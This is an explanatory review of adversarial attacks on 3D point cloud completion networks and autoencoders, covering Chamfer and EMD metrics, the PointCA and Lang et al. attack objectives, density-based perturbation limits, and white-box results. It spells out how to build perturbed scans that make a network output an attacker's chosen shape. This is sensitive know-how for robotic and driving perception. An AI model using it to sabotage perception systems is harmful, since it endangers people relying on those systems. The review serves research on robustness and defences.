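# Adversarial attacks on 3D point cloud completion networks: methods, evidence and defences

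## What point cloud completion does and what an attack on it means

Point cloud completion predicts the whole surface of an object or scene from a 3D scan that covers only part of it. The scan is a point cloud, an unordered set of 3D coordinates. A completion network is a neural network that takes this partial cloud and outputs a denser one for the full shape, including the sides the sensor never measured. Engineers want completion for driving, robotics and augmented reality, where the software that uses the output often needs an object's full extent as well as its visible face.

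An adversarial attack on such a network uses optimisation to find small shifts in the scan's points that make the network output a different shape. For example, the altered scan can still look like a chair to a person, but the network completes it as a table. *PointCA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first attack of this kind and is still the only systematic study of completion networks under attack. Most other evidence comes from related networks: autoencoders, which compress a shape and rebuild it, and classifiers, which name the object.

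### How a sensor produces a partial scan

*Denoising-While-Completing Network (DWCNet)* (Tesema, Hill and colleagues, 2025) lists LiDAR units, structured-light scanners and time-of-flight cameras as the sensors that capture point clouds directly. All three measure distance along lines of sight. A LiDAR unit, for instance, sends out laser light and calculates distance from the light that returns. Each distance, combined with the direction of the beam, gives one 3D point, and scanning in many directions gives the cloud.

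A scanner's beam stops at the first surface it meets, so a scan of a chair from the front has no points on the rear of the backrest, and a table in between would remove more. Surfaces nearly edge-on to the sensor catch few beams. Beams also spread apart with distance, so the same car yields far fewer points at sixty metres than at ten, and some materials reflect the light away from the sensor. Yu, Rao and colleagues (2023) note in *AdaPoinTr* that one car in a LiDAR scan may lack half of its points and another more than 90 percent.

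Training a network on this problem requires pairs of partial and complete clouds, but real scans can't provide the complete ones, because even careful reconstructions of real rooms have holes where the scanner had no view. In *PCN*, Yuan, Khot and colleagues (2018) instead used 30,974 computer-drawn models from eight categories, including chairs, cars and lamps. They sampled 16,384 points evenly over each model for the complete cloud. For the partial clouds, they rendered depth images from eight viewpoints and turned each image back into 3D points. Most later work uses the same method. It reproduces self-occlusion well, but the surfaces are much cleaner than in a real scan, a mismatch that Tesema and colleagues set out to measure.

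### How a network turns the scan into a shape

Yuan and colleagues define the task as predicting a set Y from a set X, where X holds points on the observed surfaces of an object and Y holds points spread evenly over the whole object. Khaled (2026), in *Deep Learning Approaches for 3D Medical Scene Completion*, credits their network, PCN, with the encoder-decoder structure that later designs modify.

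PCN's encoder passes every point through the same small network, which converts its three coordinates into a longer list of features. For each feature, the encoder then keeps only the largest value across all points, an operation called max pooling. The result does not depend on the order of the points, which matters because a point cloud has no inherent order. The encoder appends the pooled values to each point's own features and repeats the procedure once to produce a latent vector of 1,024 numbers.

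The vector is the decoder's only input, so anyone who controls it can change the output shape. The decoder first uses a fully connected network to turn the vector into 1,024 coarse points that outline the object. A folding step then bends a small flat patch of 16 points around each coarse point, for 16,384 points in all.

Two features of this design matter for attacks. First, max pooling lets a minority of points dominate the result. *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds* (Lang, Kotlicki and Avidan, 2020) notes that in an autoencoder with the same kind of pooling, a subset of the input, called the critical points, determines the reconstruction. Second, PCN's training does not force the network to keep the scanned points in its output, so an attack can make the completed cloud wrong even on the side that the sensor measured.

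The other networks that recur in this field change the route from scan to shape:

- **RFA**, short for residual feature aggregation, comes from Zhang, Yan and Xiao (2020), in *Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation*, and uses separate features for the part that the scan covers and the part that it lacks.
- **GRNet**, by Xie, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *GRNet*, spreads the points over a regular 3D grid, fills in the grid with 3D convolutions and converts it back into points.
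- **VRCNet**, by Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Relational Point Completion Network*, drafts a coarse shape with a probabilistic model and refines it from the relations between neighbouring points.
- **AdaPoinTr**, the newest of them, encodes local patches of the scan separately and uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to predict the missing patches.

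Hu and colleagues attacked PCN, RFA, GRNet and VRCNet. AdaPoinTr is the most accurate on clean scans. Yu and colleagues list its average error on the PCN test shapes as 6.53 thousandths, compared with 8.06 for RFA, 8.83 for GRNet and 9.64 for PCN. These figures do not show whether lower error goes with more resistance to attack.

A good completion network has to respond to small details in the scan. Pan and colleagues show this with a lamp whose pole has decorative knots. VRCNet outputs two complete knots when the scan contains parts of two, one when it contains part of one, and a smooth pole when it contains none. This behaviour is correct because the scan doesn't determine the shape of the hidden side, so the network must infer it from the points available. Some sensitivity to a handful of points is therefore necessary for completion.

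### Measuring the distance between two shapes

Both training and attack need a number for how far one cloud lies from another. The points have no order and no natural partners, so subtracting coordinates row by row is meaningless. The usual answer is the Chamfer distance: for every point in one cloud, find the nearest point in the other, average those distances, and do the same in the opposite direction. Two versions are in circulation. Write $r(a,B)$ for the distance from a point $a$ to its nearest neighbour in a cloud $B$. In the unsquared and halved version, CD-P, the distance between a cloud $A$ of $m$ points and a cloud $B$ of $n$ points is

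$$\text{CD-P}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a\in A}r(a,B)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b\in B}r(b,A)\right)$$

and in the squared version, CD-T, it is

$$\text{CD-T}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a\in A}r(a,B)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b\in B}r(b,A)^2$$

In the one-dimensional clouds {0, 1} and {0, 1.2}, the points at 0 coincide, and the points at 1 and 1.2 are each 0.2 from their nearest neighbour in the other cloud. The average distance in each direction is therefore 0.1, and CD-P is half the sum of the two averages, or 0.1. With squared distances, each direction averages 0.02, and CD-T is the sum, 0.04. Yuan and colleagues print a third variant, which sums the unsquared averages without halving them and gives 0.2.

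The earth mover's distance (EMD) pairs the points off one to one. For two clouds of $n$ points each, it is the smallest average distance over all possible pairings $\pi$, where $b_{\pi(i)}$ is the partner of point $a_i$:

$$\text{EMD}=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|a_i-b_{\pi(i)}\|$$

In the example it is also 0.1. The two measures give different results when clouds differ in density. Suppose one cloud has three points at 0 and one at 1, and the other has one point at 0 and three at 1. Every point coincides with a point in the other cloud, so the Chamfer distance is zero. EMD is 0.5 because two of the four points must move a distance of 1. EMD requires clouds of equal size and takes much more computation, so most papers rely on Chamfer distance. Xie and colleagues warn that networks trained to minimise Chamfer distance tend towards an average shape that loses the object's detail.

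The choice of version changes published numbers by more than an order of magnitude. PCN's average error on its own test shapes is 0.00964 in the unsquared figures of Yu and colleagues and about 0.0004 in the squared figures of Xie and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report an unsquared value of 9.63, almost the same as Yu and colleagues' 9.64, but label it as multiplied by 10,000 instead of 1,000. The choice of version can also change which network ranks higher. Among the networks that Hu and colleagues trained for their attack, VRCNet has a slightly lower clean error than RFA in CD-P (0.01055 against 0.01091) but a slightly higher one in CD-T (0.000554 against 0.0005).

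Raw errors are therefore not comparable across papers that use different versions. Ratios of two errors are more comparable, because units and the factor of one half cancel out.

### What the attacker is trying to do

An attacker can fool a classifier by raising the score of a wrong class until the predicted label changes, which is easy to check. A completion network returns thousands of coordinates and no class scores, and its output can vary continuously from a chair to a table, with many poor versions of each in between. The attacker therefore has to use a distance between shapes instead of a class score, and the evaluator has to decide how close the output must be to the target shape for the attack to count as a success.

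In the standard set-up, the source is the object that the sensor scanned, and the target is a different shape that the attacker wants the network to output. $X^P$ is the partial scan of the source and $X$ is its complete shape, $Y^P$ and $Y$ are the same two clouds for the target, and $f$ is the completion network. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a small displacement for each point, chosen to bring $f(X^P+\delta)$ close to $Y$. A perturbation limit caps how far points may move, since otherwise the attacker could replace a chair scan with a table scan. Some attacks use a soft limit instead. Lang and colleagues, for example, penalise the Chamfer distance between the altered input and the original.

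Success is then relative to how well the network performs without interference. The target normalised reconstruction error, or T-NRE, divides the attacked output's distance from the target by the error that the network makes on an honest scan of that target:

$$\text{T-NRE}=\frac{d\big(f(X^P+\delta),\,Y\big)}{d\big(f(Y^P),\,Y\big)}$$

Here $d$ is usually the Chamfer distance. If the network's output from a real scan of this table is normally 0.012 away from the complete table, and its output from the attacked chair scan is 0.024 away, T-NRE is 2. A value of 1 means that the attacked chair scan produces as good a table as a real table scan does. Values below 1 are possible because an attacker who knows the complete target can steer the output towards it, whereas with a real scan the network has to guess the hidden side. No fixed value marks failure, because an attack that achieves nothing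 scores low if the source and target were already alike and high if they were not.

The source normalised reconstruction error, S-NRE, asks how far the output has moved from the truth:

$$\text{S-NRE}=\frac{d\big(f(X^P+\delta),\,X\big)}{d\big(f(X^P),\,X\big)}$$

An S-NRE of 1 means the completed shape is as accurate as it would have been without the attack. Researchers use S-NRE mostly to test defences, which aim to bring it back to 1. If an attack meant to turn a chair into a table produces a shape that resembles neither, both S-NRE and T-NRE are high. The attacker has missed the target, but a robot reaching for the chair still has the wrong geometry. S-NRE is therefore often the more relevant ratio for safety.

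Lang and colleagues defined both ratios for autoencoders, and Hu and colleagues later adopted them for completion, but the two sets of values can't be compared directly. Lang and colleagues use the squared Chamfer distance. Hu and colleagues say that all their Chamfer figures use CD-P, which is unsquared, although the formula in their appendix leaves out the halving and the sentence before it mentions squared distances. If every point lies twice as far from the target as it does in the clean output, the ratio is 2 in CD-P and 4 in CD-T, the squared version. The denominators also differ, because an autoencoder receives the complete target and only has to copy it.

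Hu and colleagues accept that attack success has no precise definition for point cloud completion. They count an attack as successful if its T-NRE falls below a threshold they choose, so every success rate depends on that threshold. As a second check, they pass the completed shapes to classifiers and record the labels. This gives a yes-or-no answer, but the classifier's own mistakes can affect it.

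T-NRE and S-NRE both require the true complete shape, which nobody has for real scans. Xie and colleagues note, for example, that the KITTI cars researchers commonly use to test completion on real LiDAR data have no complete versions. The two ratios are therefore best suited to synthetic objects.

### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute exactly how each output point changes with each input point. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of the model, typically the encoder, and alters the scan to bring its latent vector close to the target's, expecting similar vectors to decode into similar shapes. Lang and colleagues suggest this could arise when the encoder runs on a user's device and the decoder on a server. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of the internals. Lang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues cover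 this case only through transfer tests, in which they build the altered scan on one network and feed it to another.

White-box access is a generous assumption for a manufacturer's private model, but less so for a system that reuses a public one. Yuan and colleagues, for example, released PCN's code and trained weights.

### Why partial scans are harder to alter unnoticed

Studies of attacks on classifiers mostly use complete synthetic shapes with points spread evenly over the surface, so one perturbation limit suits every point. In a partial scan the density varies, because a surface facing the sensor collects many points and one that slopes away collects few. Moving a point by 0.03 puts it visibly off the surface where neighbouring points are 0.01 apart, but the same move is hard to notice where they are 0.05 apart.

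Hu and colleagues score each point by adding the average distance to its nearest neighbours to a multiple of the spread of those distances. A high score marks a sparse or uneven neighbourhood. They find that the scores are far more erratic in partial clouds than in complete ones, and conclude that a uniform perturbation limit is too strict for some points and too loose for others. An attacker who uses a uniform limit therefore leaves outliers in dense regions, where an inspector or a filter can find them.

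Their partial clouds are rendered from clean models, though, whereas real scans contain stray points. In a collection of real indoor scans, Tesema and colleagues found points from walls, floors and neighbouring objects mixed in with those of the target object. A displaced point may therefore be easier to hide in a real scan than in a clean rendering.

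## How the adversarial point clouds are constructed

To build an adversarial point cloud, an attacker starts with a clean scan and chooses a target shape. The attacker then calculates how far the network's output is from the target and shifts the scan's points step by step to reduce this distance, while keeping the altered scan close to the original. Lang and colleagues made the first attack of this kind on a network that outputs shapes, a point cloud autoencoder, and Hu and colleagues adapted the idea to completion networks in PointCA. The two methods differ most in how they limit changes to the scan. Lang and colleagues penalize distance from the original, whereas PointCA gives each point its own hard limit on how far it can move.

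### Two objectives for attacking an autoencoder

The autoencoder takes 2,048 points, scaled to fit inside a unit cube. Its encoder processes each point separately, then max-pools the results into a latent vector of 128 numbers. A small fully connected decoder turns this vector back into 2,048 points. The attack changes only the input coordinates, not the trained weights.

Let $S$ be the clean source cloud, $T$ the target cloud, $\delta$ the perturbation, $E$ the encoder and $g$ the whole autoencoder. CD is the squared Chamfer distance, called CD-T above. In the latent attack, which uses the gradients of the encoder alone, the attacker looks for the perturbation that minimises

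$$\|E(S+\delta)-E(T)\|_2+\lambda\,\text{CD}(S+\delta,\,S)$$

The left-hand term is the straight-line distance between the latent vectors of the altered cloud and the target. The right-hand term, weighted by $\lambda$, grows as the altered cloud departs from the source. The attacker never calculates the decoder's output, so the objective can't account for any small differences between vectors that the decoder turns into large differences in shape.

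The output attack requires the gradients of the decoder as well. It keeps the same penalty but measures the finished shape directly:

$$\text{CD}\big(g(S+\delta),\,T\big)+\lambda\,\text{CD}(S+\delta,\,S)$$

Lang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the output attack and to 150 for the latent attack, mostly because the terms being balanced are in different units. In the output attack, both terms are squared Chamfer distances of similar size, so equal weights balance them. In the latent attack, the source penalty averages about 0.0005, so without a large weight it would have little effect compared with the distance between two 128-dimensional vectors. Raising $\lambda$ keeps the altered cloud closer to the source but makes the output a worse copy of the target, so an attacker can choose the trade-off.

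The search runs for 500 steps with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each coordinate. From step 400, the program measures how far the output is from the target and keeps the best result. Each cloud takes about 0.7 seconds on an Nvidia Titan Xp graphics card.

Max pooling strongly influences which points move. Each of the 128 numbers in the latent vector comes from the one point that scores highest on that feature, so at any step at most 128 of the 2,048 points, about 6 percent, are pushed towards the target. The others respond only to the distance penalty until they become the highest scorer on a feature. The attacker can raise a feature by moving any suitable point until it scores above the current maximum, but can lower it only by moving the point that holds the maximum. This fits Lang and colleagues' observation that their attack shifts some points to create the target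 and others because they would have prevented it.

### Choosing a target near the source

An attacker who wants a bench to be reconstructed as a car can usually accept any car, so Lang and colleagues choose targets that are close to the source. For each source, they find the five shapes in the target class with the smallest Chamfer distance to it, run the attack with each as the target, and keep the result with the lowest sum of input distortion and output error. A nearby target helps because an autoencoder's output depends closely on the geometry of its input. If the two shapes already occupy much of the same space, fewer points have to leave the source's surface.

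Lang and colleagues tested this and other design choices by changing one at a time in the output attack. In the results below, an off-surface point is more than 0.05 from every point of the clean source, and both reported distances are squared Chamfer distances multiplied by 1,000.

| Version of the output attack | Off-surface points | Distance from source | Distance from target | T-NRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
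| Standard | 24 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| Random target from the class | 36 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 2.01 |
| Nearest target only, no choice among five | 28 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Only targets that a classifier recognises | 26 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Penalty on each point's displacement | 28 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.38 |
| Extra penalty on the farthest point | 30 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 1.58 |

Random targets did the most damage, nearly doubling T-NRE and leaving about 50% more off-surface points. When only the nearest target was available, T-NRE fell slightly even though the output was farther from the target in absolute terms. This is probably because the autoencoder also reconstructs those targets less accurately from a clean input, which increases T-NRE's denominator.

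Choosing a nearby target can make an attack less meaningful, because the closest member of a class is often atypical. In one example, the target for an attack on a boat was a narrow aeroplane without wings, which a classifier mistook for a boat even in its clean version. Excluding such targets worsens the output attack only slightly, as the table shows, but raises the latent attack's T-NRE from 2.16 to 2.38. For some pairs of classes, no close target exists. When Lang and colleagues tried to turn one chair into a car, a display and a loudspeaker, the proportions differed so much that the altered chairs were visibly distorted.

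The selection procedure also gives the latent attack an advantage that encoder access alone would not, because it uses the autoencoder's final output to choose among five targets and among the last hundred steps. An attacker would therefore need to see the decoder's output, but not know how the decoder works. This is plausible when a server returns the reconstructed shape, and less so when the output stays inside a vehicle.

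Hu and colleagues choose PointCA's targets in a similar way, from the five complete shapes in each class nearest to the complete source. They include all five in their averages rather than only the best, which makes their test harder for the attacker.

### How points slide along a surface

The Chamfer distance measures how far each point is from its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, regardless of where the point started. If 100 points in a straight row, 0.02 apart, all move 0.02 along the row, 99 of them land exactly where another point used to be. Only the leading altered point and the rearmost clean point have no exact match in the other cloud, so CD-P is 0.0002. If the points instead move 0.02 at right angles to the row, each is 0.02 from its nearest neighbour and CD-P is 0.02, a hundred times as much. Even a slide of 0.1 along the row, five times the spacing, gives a CD-P of only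 0.003.

Points on a scanned surface can therefore move far with only a small penalty, as long as they stay on the surface and leave no large gap. To a person, the result looks like the same object sampled slightly differently, but the network receives different coordinates, some of which may be the ones needed to match the target's features.

Lang and colleagues tested how much this freedom helps the attack by replacing the Chamfer penalty with one on each point's distance from its starting position, which penalises a slide along the surface as much as an equal move off it. T-NRE rose from 1.11 to 1.38. Part of that rise may come from the balance between the two terms, since the altered clouds also ended up closer to the source in Chamfer distance, as they would under a larger $\lambda$. But the number of off-surface points also rose, from 24 to 28, which a stricter penalty would not explain.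 The latent attack got worse on both measures, with 38 off-surface points and a T-NRE of 2.53.

Because Chamfer distance averages over all points, it can also stay small when a few points stray far from the surface. If 24 of the 2,048 points strayed by 0.19 each and the rest stayed in place, the average squared distance from the altered cloud to the clean one would be about 0.0004, close to the total distortion in the standard attack. This is less useful to an attacker, because the stray points look like specks floating around the object, and a person or a filter can spot them.

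To address this, Lang and colleagues also tried penalising the farthest point. With a small weight, the added penalty did not change the number of off-surface points, and with a large one it increased the number to 30 and T-NRE to 1.58. They conclude that the penalty restricts the search too much. It also acts on only one point at a time, so it can reduce the largest distance without reducing the number of off-surface points.

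To show how an attack develops, Lang and colleagues moved each point of a bench in a straight line from its clean position to its final one and passed the intermediate clouds through the autoencoder. The output changed smoothly from a bench into a car. Some points left the surface early and were back on it at the end, which they interpret as the search trying out points and then returning those that aren't needed. However, straight-line movement can't show a point leaving and returning to its starting position. A point that ends up elsewhere on a curved or folded surface would also appear to leave the surface and return, because the straight path between two places on such a surface passes through empty space.

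### From rebuilding a shape to completing one

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so an attacker has to break the strong link between input and output. Completion networks instead learn from pairs in which the correct output contains whole regions missing from the input. Hu and colleagues point out that nothing explicitly forces the network to retain the input in its output, so the measured regions can change as well as the hidden ones.

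Completion could make some attacks easier, because different objects can look alike from one side. A flat upright panel might be the front of a cabinet or the back of a sofa, and a small perturbation might be enough to make the network complete the wrong one. The PointCA tests do not isolate this effect. They choose targets whose complete shapes are close to the source's, but objects with close complete shapes do not necessarily have the most similar partial scans.

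PointCA comes in two versions, which differ in what the attacker knows about the target. Geometry PointCA assumes the complete target cloud $Y$. In the notation from the previous section, with $X^P$ for the partial scan of the source and $f$ for the completion network, it minimises

$$\text{CD}\big(f(X^P+\delta),\,Y\big)$$

This attack is the output attack with two changes. The network receives a partial scan, and a limit on how far each point can move replaces the penalty on distance from the source.

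Latent PointCA is for an attacker who has only a partial scan of the target, $Y^P$. The attacker might have pointed a depth camera at a real table, for instance, and have no model of its far side. With $E$ for the completion network's encoder, the attacker minimises

$$\|E(X^P+\delta)-E(Y^P)\|_2+\mu\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(E(Y^P)\,\|\,E(X^P+\delta)\big)$$

where the weight $\mu$ balances the two terms. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a distribution $p$ and a distribution $q$ over the same set of outcomes, it is

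$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. If $p$ is (0.5, 0.5) and $q$ is (0.9, 0.1), the divergence is 0.51, but swapping them gives 0.37. Hu and colleagues put the target first, which makes the penalty steepest for features that are strong in the target and weak in the altered scan. The straight-line distance depends on the absolute size of the differences, and the KL term adds a comparison of each feature's share of the total.

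Hu and colleagues take both terms from earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, whose encoders output the parameters of a probability distribution. Most completion encoders output numbers that can be negative and need not sum to one. Hu and colleagues' equation applies the KL divergence directly to these outputs, so an implementation has to convert them into distributions first, for example with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one.

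Matching latent vectors limits how well the attack can do. PCN's decoder receives only the latent vector, so if the adversarial scan's vector were identical to the target scan's, PCN would output exactly the shape it completes from the real target scan, including any mistakes, and T-NRE would be 1. Geometry PointCA is not limited in this way. If a decoder also uses other information from the scan, even a perfect match between the encoder's vectors would not fully determine the output.

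Latent PointCA assumes that the attacker lacks the complete target, yet in its tests Hu and colleagues select targets by comparing complete shapes. A real attacker would have to compare partial scans or pick a target by eye, and could end up with a less suitable one. How much this would weaken the attack is unclear, but the random-target test on autoencoders suggests that a poor choice can make an attack much less effective.

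### A movement limit that follows the density of the scan

Because a uniform limit suits partial scans badly, Hu and colleagues compute a separate limit for each point from the spacing around it. For point $i$, let $d_{i,1},\dots,d_{i,k}$ be the distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the clean scan. Their mean measures how sparse the neighbourhood is:

$$\bar d_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}d_{i,l}$$

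Their standard deviation measures how uneven it is:

$$\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\big(d_{i,l}-\bar d_i\big)^2}$$

The limit $\varepsilon_i$ is a weighted sum of the two, multiplied by a scale $\eta$ that applies to the whole scan:

$$\varepsilon_i=\eta\,(\bar d_i+t\,\sigma_i)$$

For example, with eight neighbours, $t=3$ and $\eta=1.5$, a point in a dense region with a mean neighbour distance of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.005 has a limit of 1.5 × (0.02 + 3 × 0.005) = 0.0525. A point in a sparse region, with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02, has a limit of 1.5 × (0.06 + 3 × 0.02) = 0.18.

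The two limits are similar relative to the local spacing. The dense point can move up to 2.6 times its mean neighbour distance, and the sparse point up to 3 times. Under a uniform limit of 0.1, the dense point could move up to five times its mean neighbour distance, but the sparse point only 1.7 times.

Read literally, the formula still lets a point move beyond its nearest neighbour whenever $\eta$ is at least 1, since the mean distance to eight neighbours can't be smaller than the distance to the closest. The table below applies the formula to points on an ideal square grid, again with eight neighbours and $t=3$, and gives all values in multiples of the grid spacing. The main experiments used $\eta$ values of 2.5 and 5, so the scale in the last column is closer to practice than that in the worked example.

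| Position of the point | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Limit at η = 1.5 | Limit at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a surface that faces the sensor | 1.21 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| Edge of the same surface | 1.48 | 0.46 | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Middle of a surface tilted by 60 degrees | 1.81 | 0.51 | 5.0 | 16.7 |

On a scan 45 points across, 9.4 spacings is about a fifth of the object's width. Points in the edge row have neighbours on only one side, which raises both the mean and the deviation, so they can move about 1.5 times as far as points in the middle. The visible part of an object often ends at these edges, and the network must predict what lies beyond. The formula therefore gives the attacker extra freedom in places that may well influence the completion.

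Stray points can move even further. A point of sensor noise 0.2 from its nearest neighbour has a mean neighbour distance of at least 0.2, so at $\eta=1.5$ its limit is at least 0.3, enough to bring it onto the object's surface. The clean renderings in these experiments contain few such points, but real scans contain them.

### What the neighbourhood size and t change

The number of neighbours $k$ and the weight $t$ each change both the overall size of the limits and how they vary across the scan. If a test varies only $k$ or only $t$, its results could therefore reflect either change or both.

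With $t=0$ the deviation drops out, and the two points in the worked example have limits of 0.03 and 0.09, a ratio of 3. With $t=3$ the limits are 0.0525 and 0.18, a ratio of 3.4. Raising $t$ therefore mostly loosens both limits, by 75 percent for the dense point and 100 percent for the sparse one. If $\eta$ stays fixed while $t$ rises, the attack should improve just because the points can move farther. To test whether unevenness is useful information in itself, one would have to lower $\eta$ as $t$ rises to keep the average limit constant.

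A larger neighbourhood also loosens the limit, even at uniform density. On the square grid, the four nearest neighbours all lie exactly one spacing away, so the deviation is zero and the score in brackets equals 1 spacing. With $t=3$, the score rises to 1.9 spacings for eight neighbours and 3.8 for 24.

The number of neighbours also affects accuracy. With very few, one accidental gap or cluster can change the score considerably, while with many, the calculation includes points across edges and in regions of different density, so the limit is no longer local. Lang and colleagues describe much the same trade-off for a filter that finds off-surface points by their average distance to their neighbours, where a small neighbourhood makes the measure noisy and a large one makes it less able to tell stray points from good ones.

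### The optimisation loop

Geometry PointCA and Latent PointCA use the same loop and differ only in the objective that they pass to it:

1. Compute a limit for every point from the clean scan. The limits stay fixed from then on, even though the neighbours will move.
2. Add random noise to the clean scan as a starting position.
3. Run the altered scan through the network, or through the encoder alone for Latent PointCA, and evaluate the objective.
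4. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of change of the objective for each coordinate of each point.
5. Shift every coordinate by a fixed step $\beta$ against the sign of its gradient.
6. Measure each point's total displacement from its clean position and shorten any that exceeds the limit.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a number of passes fixed in advance, then return the altered scan.

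The signed step uses only the sign of each gradient component, not its size. If a point's gradient is (0.8, −0.002, 0.1) and $\beta$ is 0.01, the point moves by (−0.01, 0.01, −0.01), although the second coordinate hardly affects the objective. This makes progress quick and predictable, but some of the movement achieves almost nothing. Adam, the method used against the autoencoder, also evens out large and small gradients, but it uses a running average over many steps.

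Clipping shortens the displacement without changing its direction. If the dense point from the worked example has moved by (0.06, 0.03, 0.02) in total, its displacement has length 0.07, which exceeds the limit of 0.0525. The loop multiplies all three numbers by 0.0525/0.07, or 0.75, which gives (0.045, 0.0225, 0.015). The next pass may push the point against the limit again, move it along the limit in a better direction, or bring it back inside.

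PointCA adjusts how far each point may move, but the limit is the same in every direction. A point with a limit of 0.18 may move 0.18 along the surface or 0.18 straight out of it, and nothing else in PointCA's objective favours moving along the surface. The Chamfer penalty in Lang and colleagues' attack, by contrast, discourages moves off the surface while permitting long slides along it.

Hu and colleagues say that the Chamfer distance between altered and clean scans stays below 0.01. If they mean CD-P, the unsquared version, that is surprisingly low for limits this wide. With $\eta=2.5$ and the other settings of the worked example, the dense point's limit is 0.0875. If all points had that spacing and moved to their limits in random directions, they would end up about 0.044 off the surface on average, and CD-P would be at least 0.022. So if the reported figure is CD-P, either most points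 stay well inside their limits, or they move mainly along the surface, or the program scales the limits down further than the formula does. The paper links to no code that could be used to check this.

Max pooling might be one reason why many points stay inside. In PCN, a point that supplies no maximum in either pooling step has a gradient of zero, so the signed step leaves it at its random starting position and only a minority of points move. This explanation would not apply to a network like GRNet, which spreads all points over a grid before processing them.

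Hu and colleagues compared the density-based limit with two uniform limits from earlier attacks on classifiers. The channelwise limit caps each coordinate separately, so a point can move up to 1.7 times the cap along a diagonal. The pointwise limit caps how far each point can move, with the same cap for every point. On PCN and RFA, the density-based limit gave a lower T-NRE and fewer outliers than either uniform limit for the same overall change to the scan, so looser limits alone can't explain its advantage.

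The outlier count deserves more caution because PointCA should do well on it almost by design. The count comes from statistical outlier removal (SOR), which flags points with an unusually large average distance to their neighbours, and PointCA sets its limits from that same average distance in the clean scan. A person viewing the scan, or a filter that fits a smooth surface and measures each point's distance from it, might rank the three limits differently.

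## White-box experiments on autoencoders and completion networks

Lang and colleagues show that an attacker with full access to an autoencoder can make it output a chosen shape almost as accurately as it reconstructs a clean example of that shape. Hu and colleagues show that completion networks are also vulnerable, but they match the target less closely. Their output under attack is on average 1.4 to 1.9 times as far from the target as their output from a real scan of the target. Both studies give stronger evidence that attacks stop the network from producing the true shape than that they make it produce the attacker's chosen one.

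### Results on an autoencoder

Lang and colleagues used shapes from the 13 largest classes in ShapeNet, a public collection of computer-drawn models. They trained the autoencoder on 85 percent of the shapes and drew all sources and targets from another 10 percent that they kept out of training. They picked 25 sources at random from each class. For each source and each of the 12 other classes, they ran the attack on five candidate targets and kept the best result, which gave 25 × 13 × 12 = 3,900 source-target pairs.

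They also report an untargeted version, in which the attacker accepts any wrong class. For each of the 325 sources, this version compares the results for the 12 target classes and keeps only the one with the lowest sum of input distortion and output error. In the table, the distance from the source is the squared Chamfer distance multiplied by 1,000. The last column gives the share of outputs that a classifier still assigned to the source's class.

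| Attack | Distance from source | T-NRE | S-NRE | Still labelled as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output attack, forced target class | 0.44 | 1.11 | 24.67 | 11.4% |
| Latent attack, forced target class | 0.53 | 2.16 | 18.64 | 17.7% |
| Output attack, any wrong class | 0.12 | 0.91 | 8.88 | 31.4% |
| Latent attack, any wrong class | 0.32 | 1.07 | 9.04 | 28.6% |

With a forced target class, the output attack's error is only 11 percent above the autoencoder's normal error on the target. The latent attack, which uses only the encoder's gradients, has roughly twice the normal error. The choice of targets doesn't seem to explain this. Lang and colleagues got the same results when they chose targets by distance between latent vectors instead of distance between shapes, because the two measures rank the neighbours almost identically. The more likely cause is that the latent attack's objective doesn't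 account for what the decoder does with the remaining difference between the vectors.

All these ratios use squared distances, which exaggerates large errors. Their square roots roughly give the ratios in ordinary lengths: 1.05 for the output attack's T-NRE, 1.47 for the latent attack's, and about 5 and 4.3 for the two S-NRE values. So the attacked output is about five times as far from the true shape as a normal reconstruction, rather than 25 times.

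The untargeted output attack does less damage than the targeted one. S-NRE drops from 24.67 to 8.88, and the classifier still recognises the source in almost a third of cases. The attacker does gain in other ways, since the input changes only about a quarter as much and T-NRE falls below 1. The selection rule tends to pick shapes that were already similar, so most source classes end up with one or two common target classes. In one example, a bench becomes a sofa. An attacker who wanted to cause a collision would do better to choose the result with the highest S-NRE, which Lang and colleagues did not try.

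The output attack also worked on a different dataset, ModelNet40. T-NRE was 1.13 on its ten largest classes, with 1,024 points per shape instead of 2,048. These classes included bottles, vases and toilets, so the result isn't specific to the original categories. However, the autoencoder had the same architecture, and the shapes were again clean computer models.

### How often a classifier recognised the target

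A low T-NRE means the output is close to the target in space, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is recognisable as the target. Lang and colleagues therefore passed the outputs to PointNet, a widely used point cloud classifier, which they had trained on the same shapes as the autoencoder. They also ran it on reconstructions of the clean targets to see how recognisable these were without an attack.

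| Input to the autoencoder | Target class | Source class | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean target | 64.6% | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Output attack | 55.3% | 11.4% | 33.3% |
| Latent attack | 45.8% | 17.7% | 36.5% |
| Clean target, recognisable shapes only | 90.9% | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| Output attack, recognisable targets only | 76.0% | 5.3% | 18.7% |
| Latent attack, recognisable targets only | 59.0% | 13.7% | 27.3% |

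The output attack reached the target class in only 55.3 percent of cases, despite a T-NRE of 1.11. The classifier labelled only 64.6 percent of the clean targets correctly, because many are untypical of their class. Most of the attack's apparent failures therefore come from targets that the classifier mislabels even without an attack.

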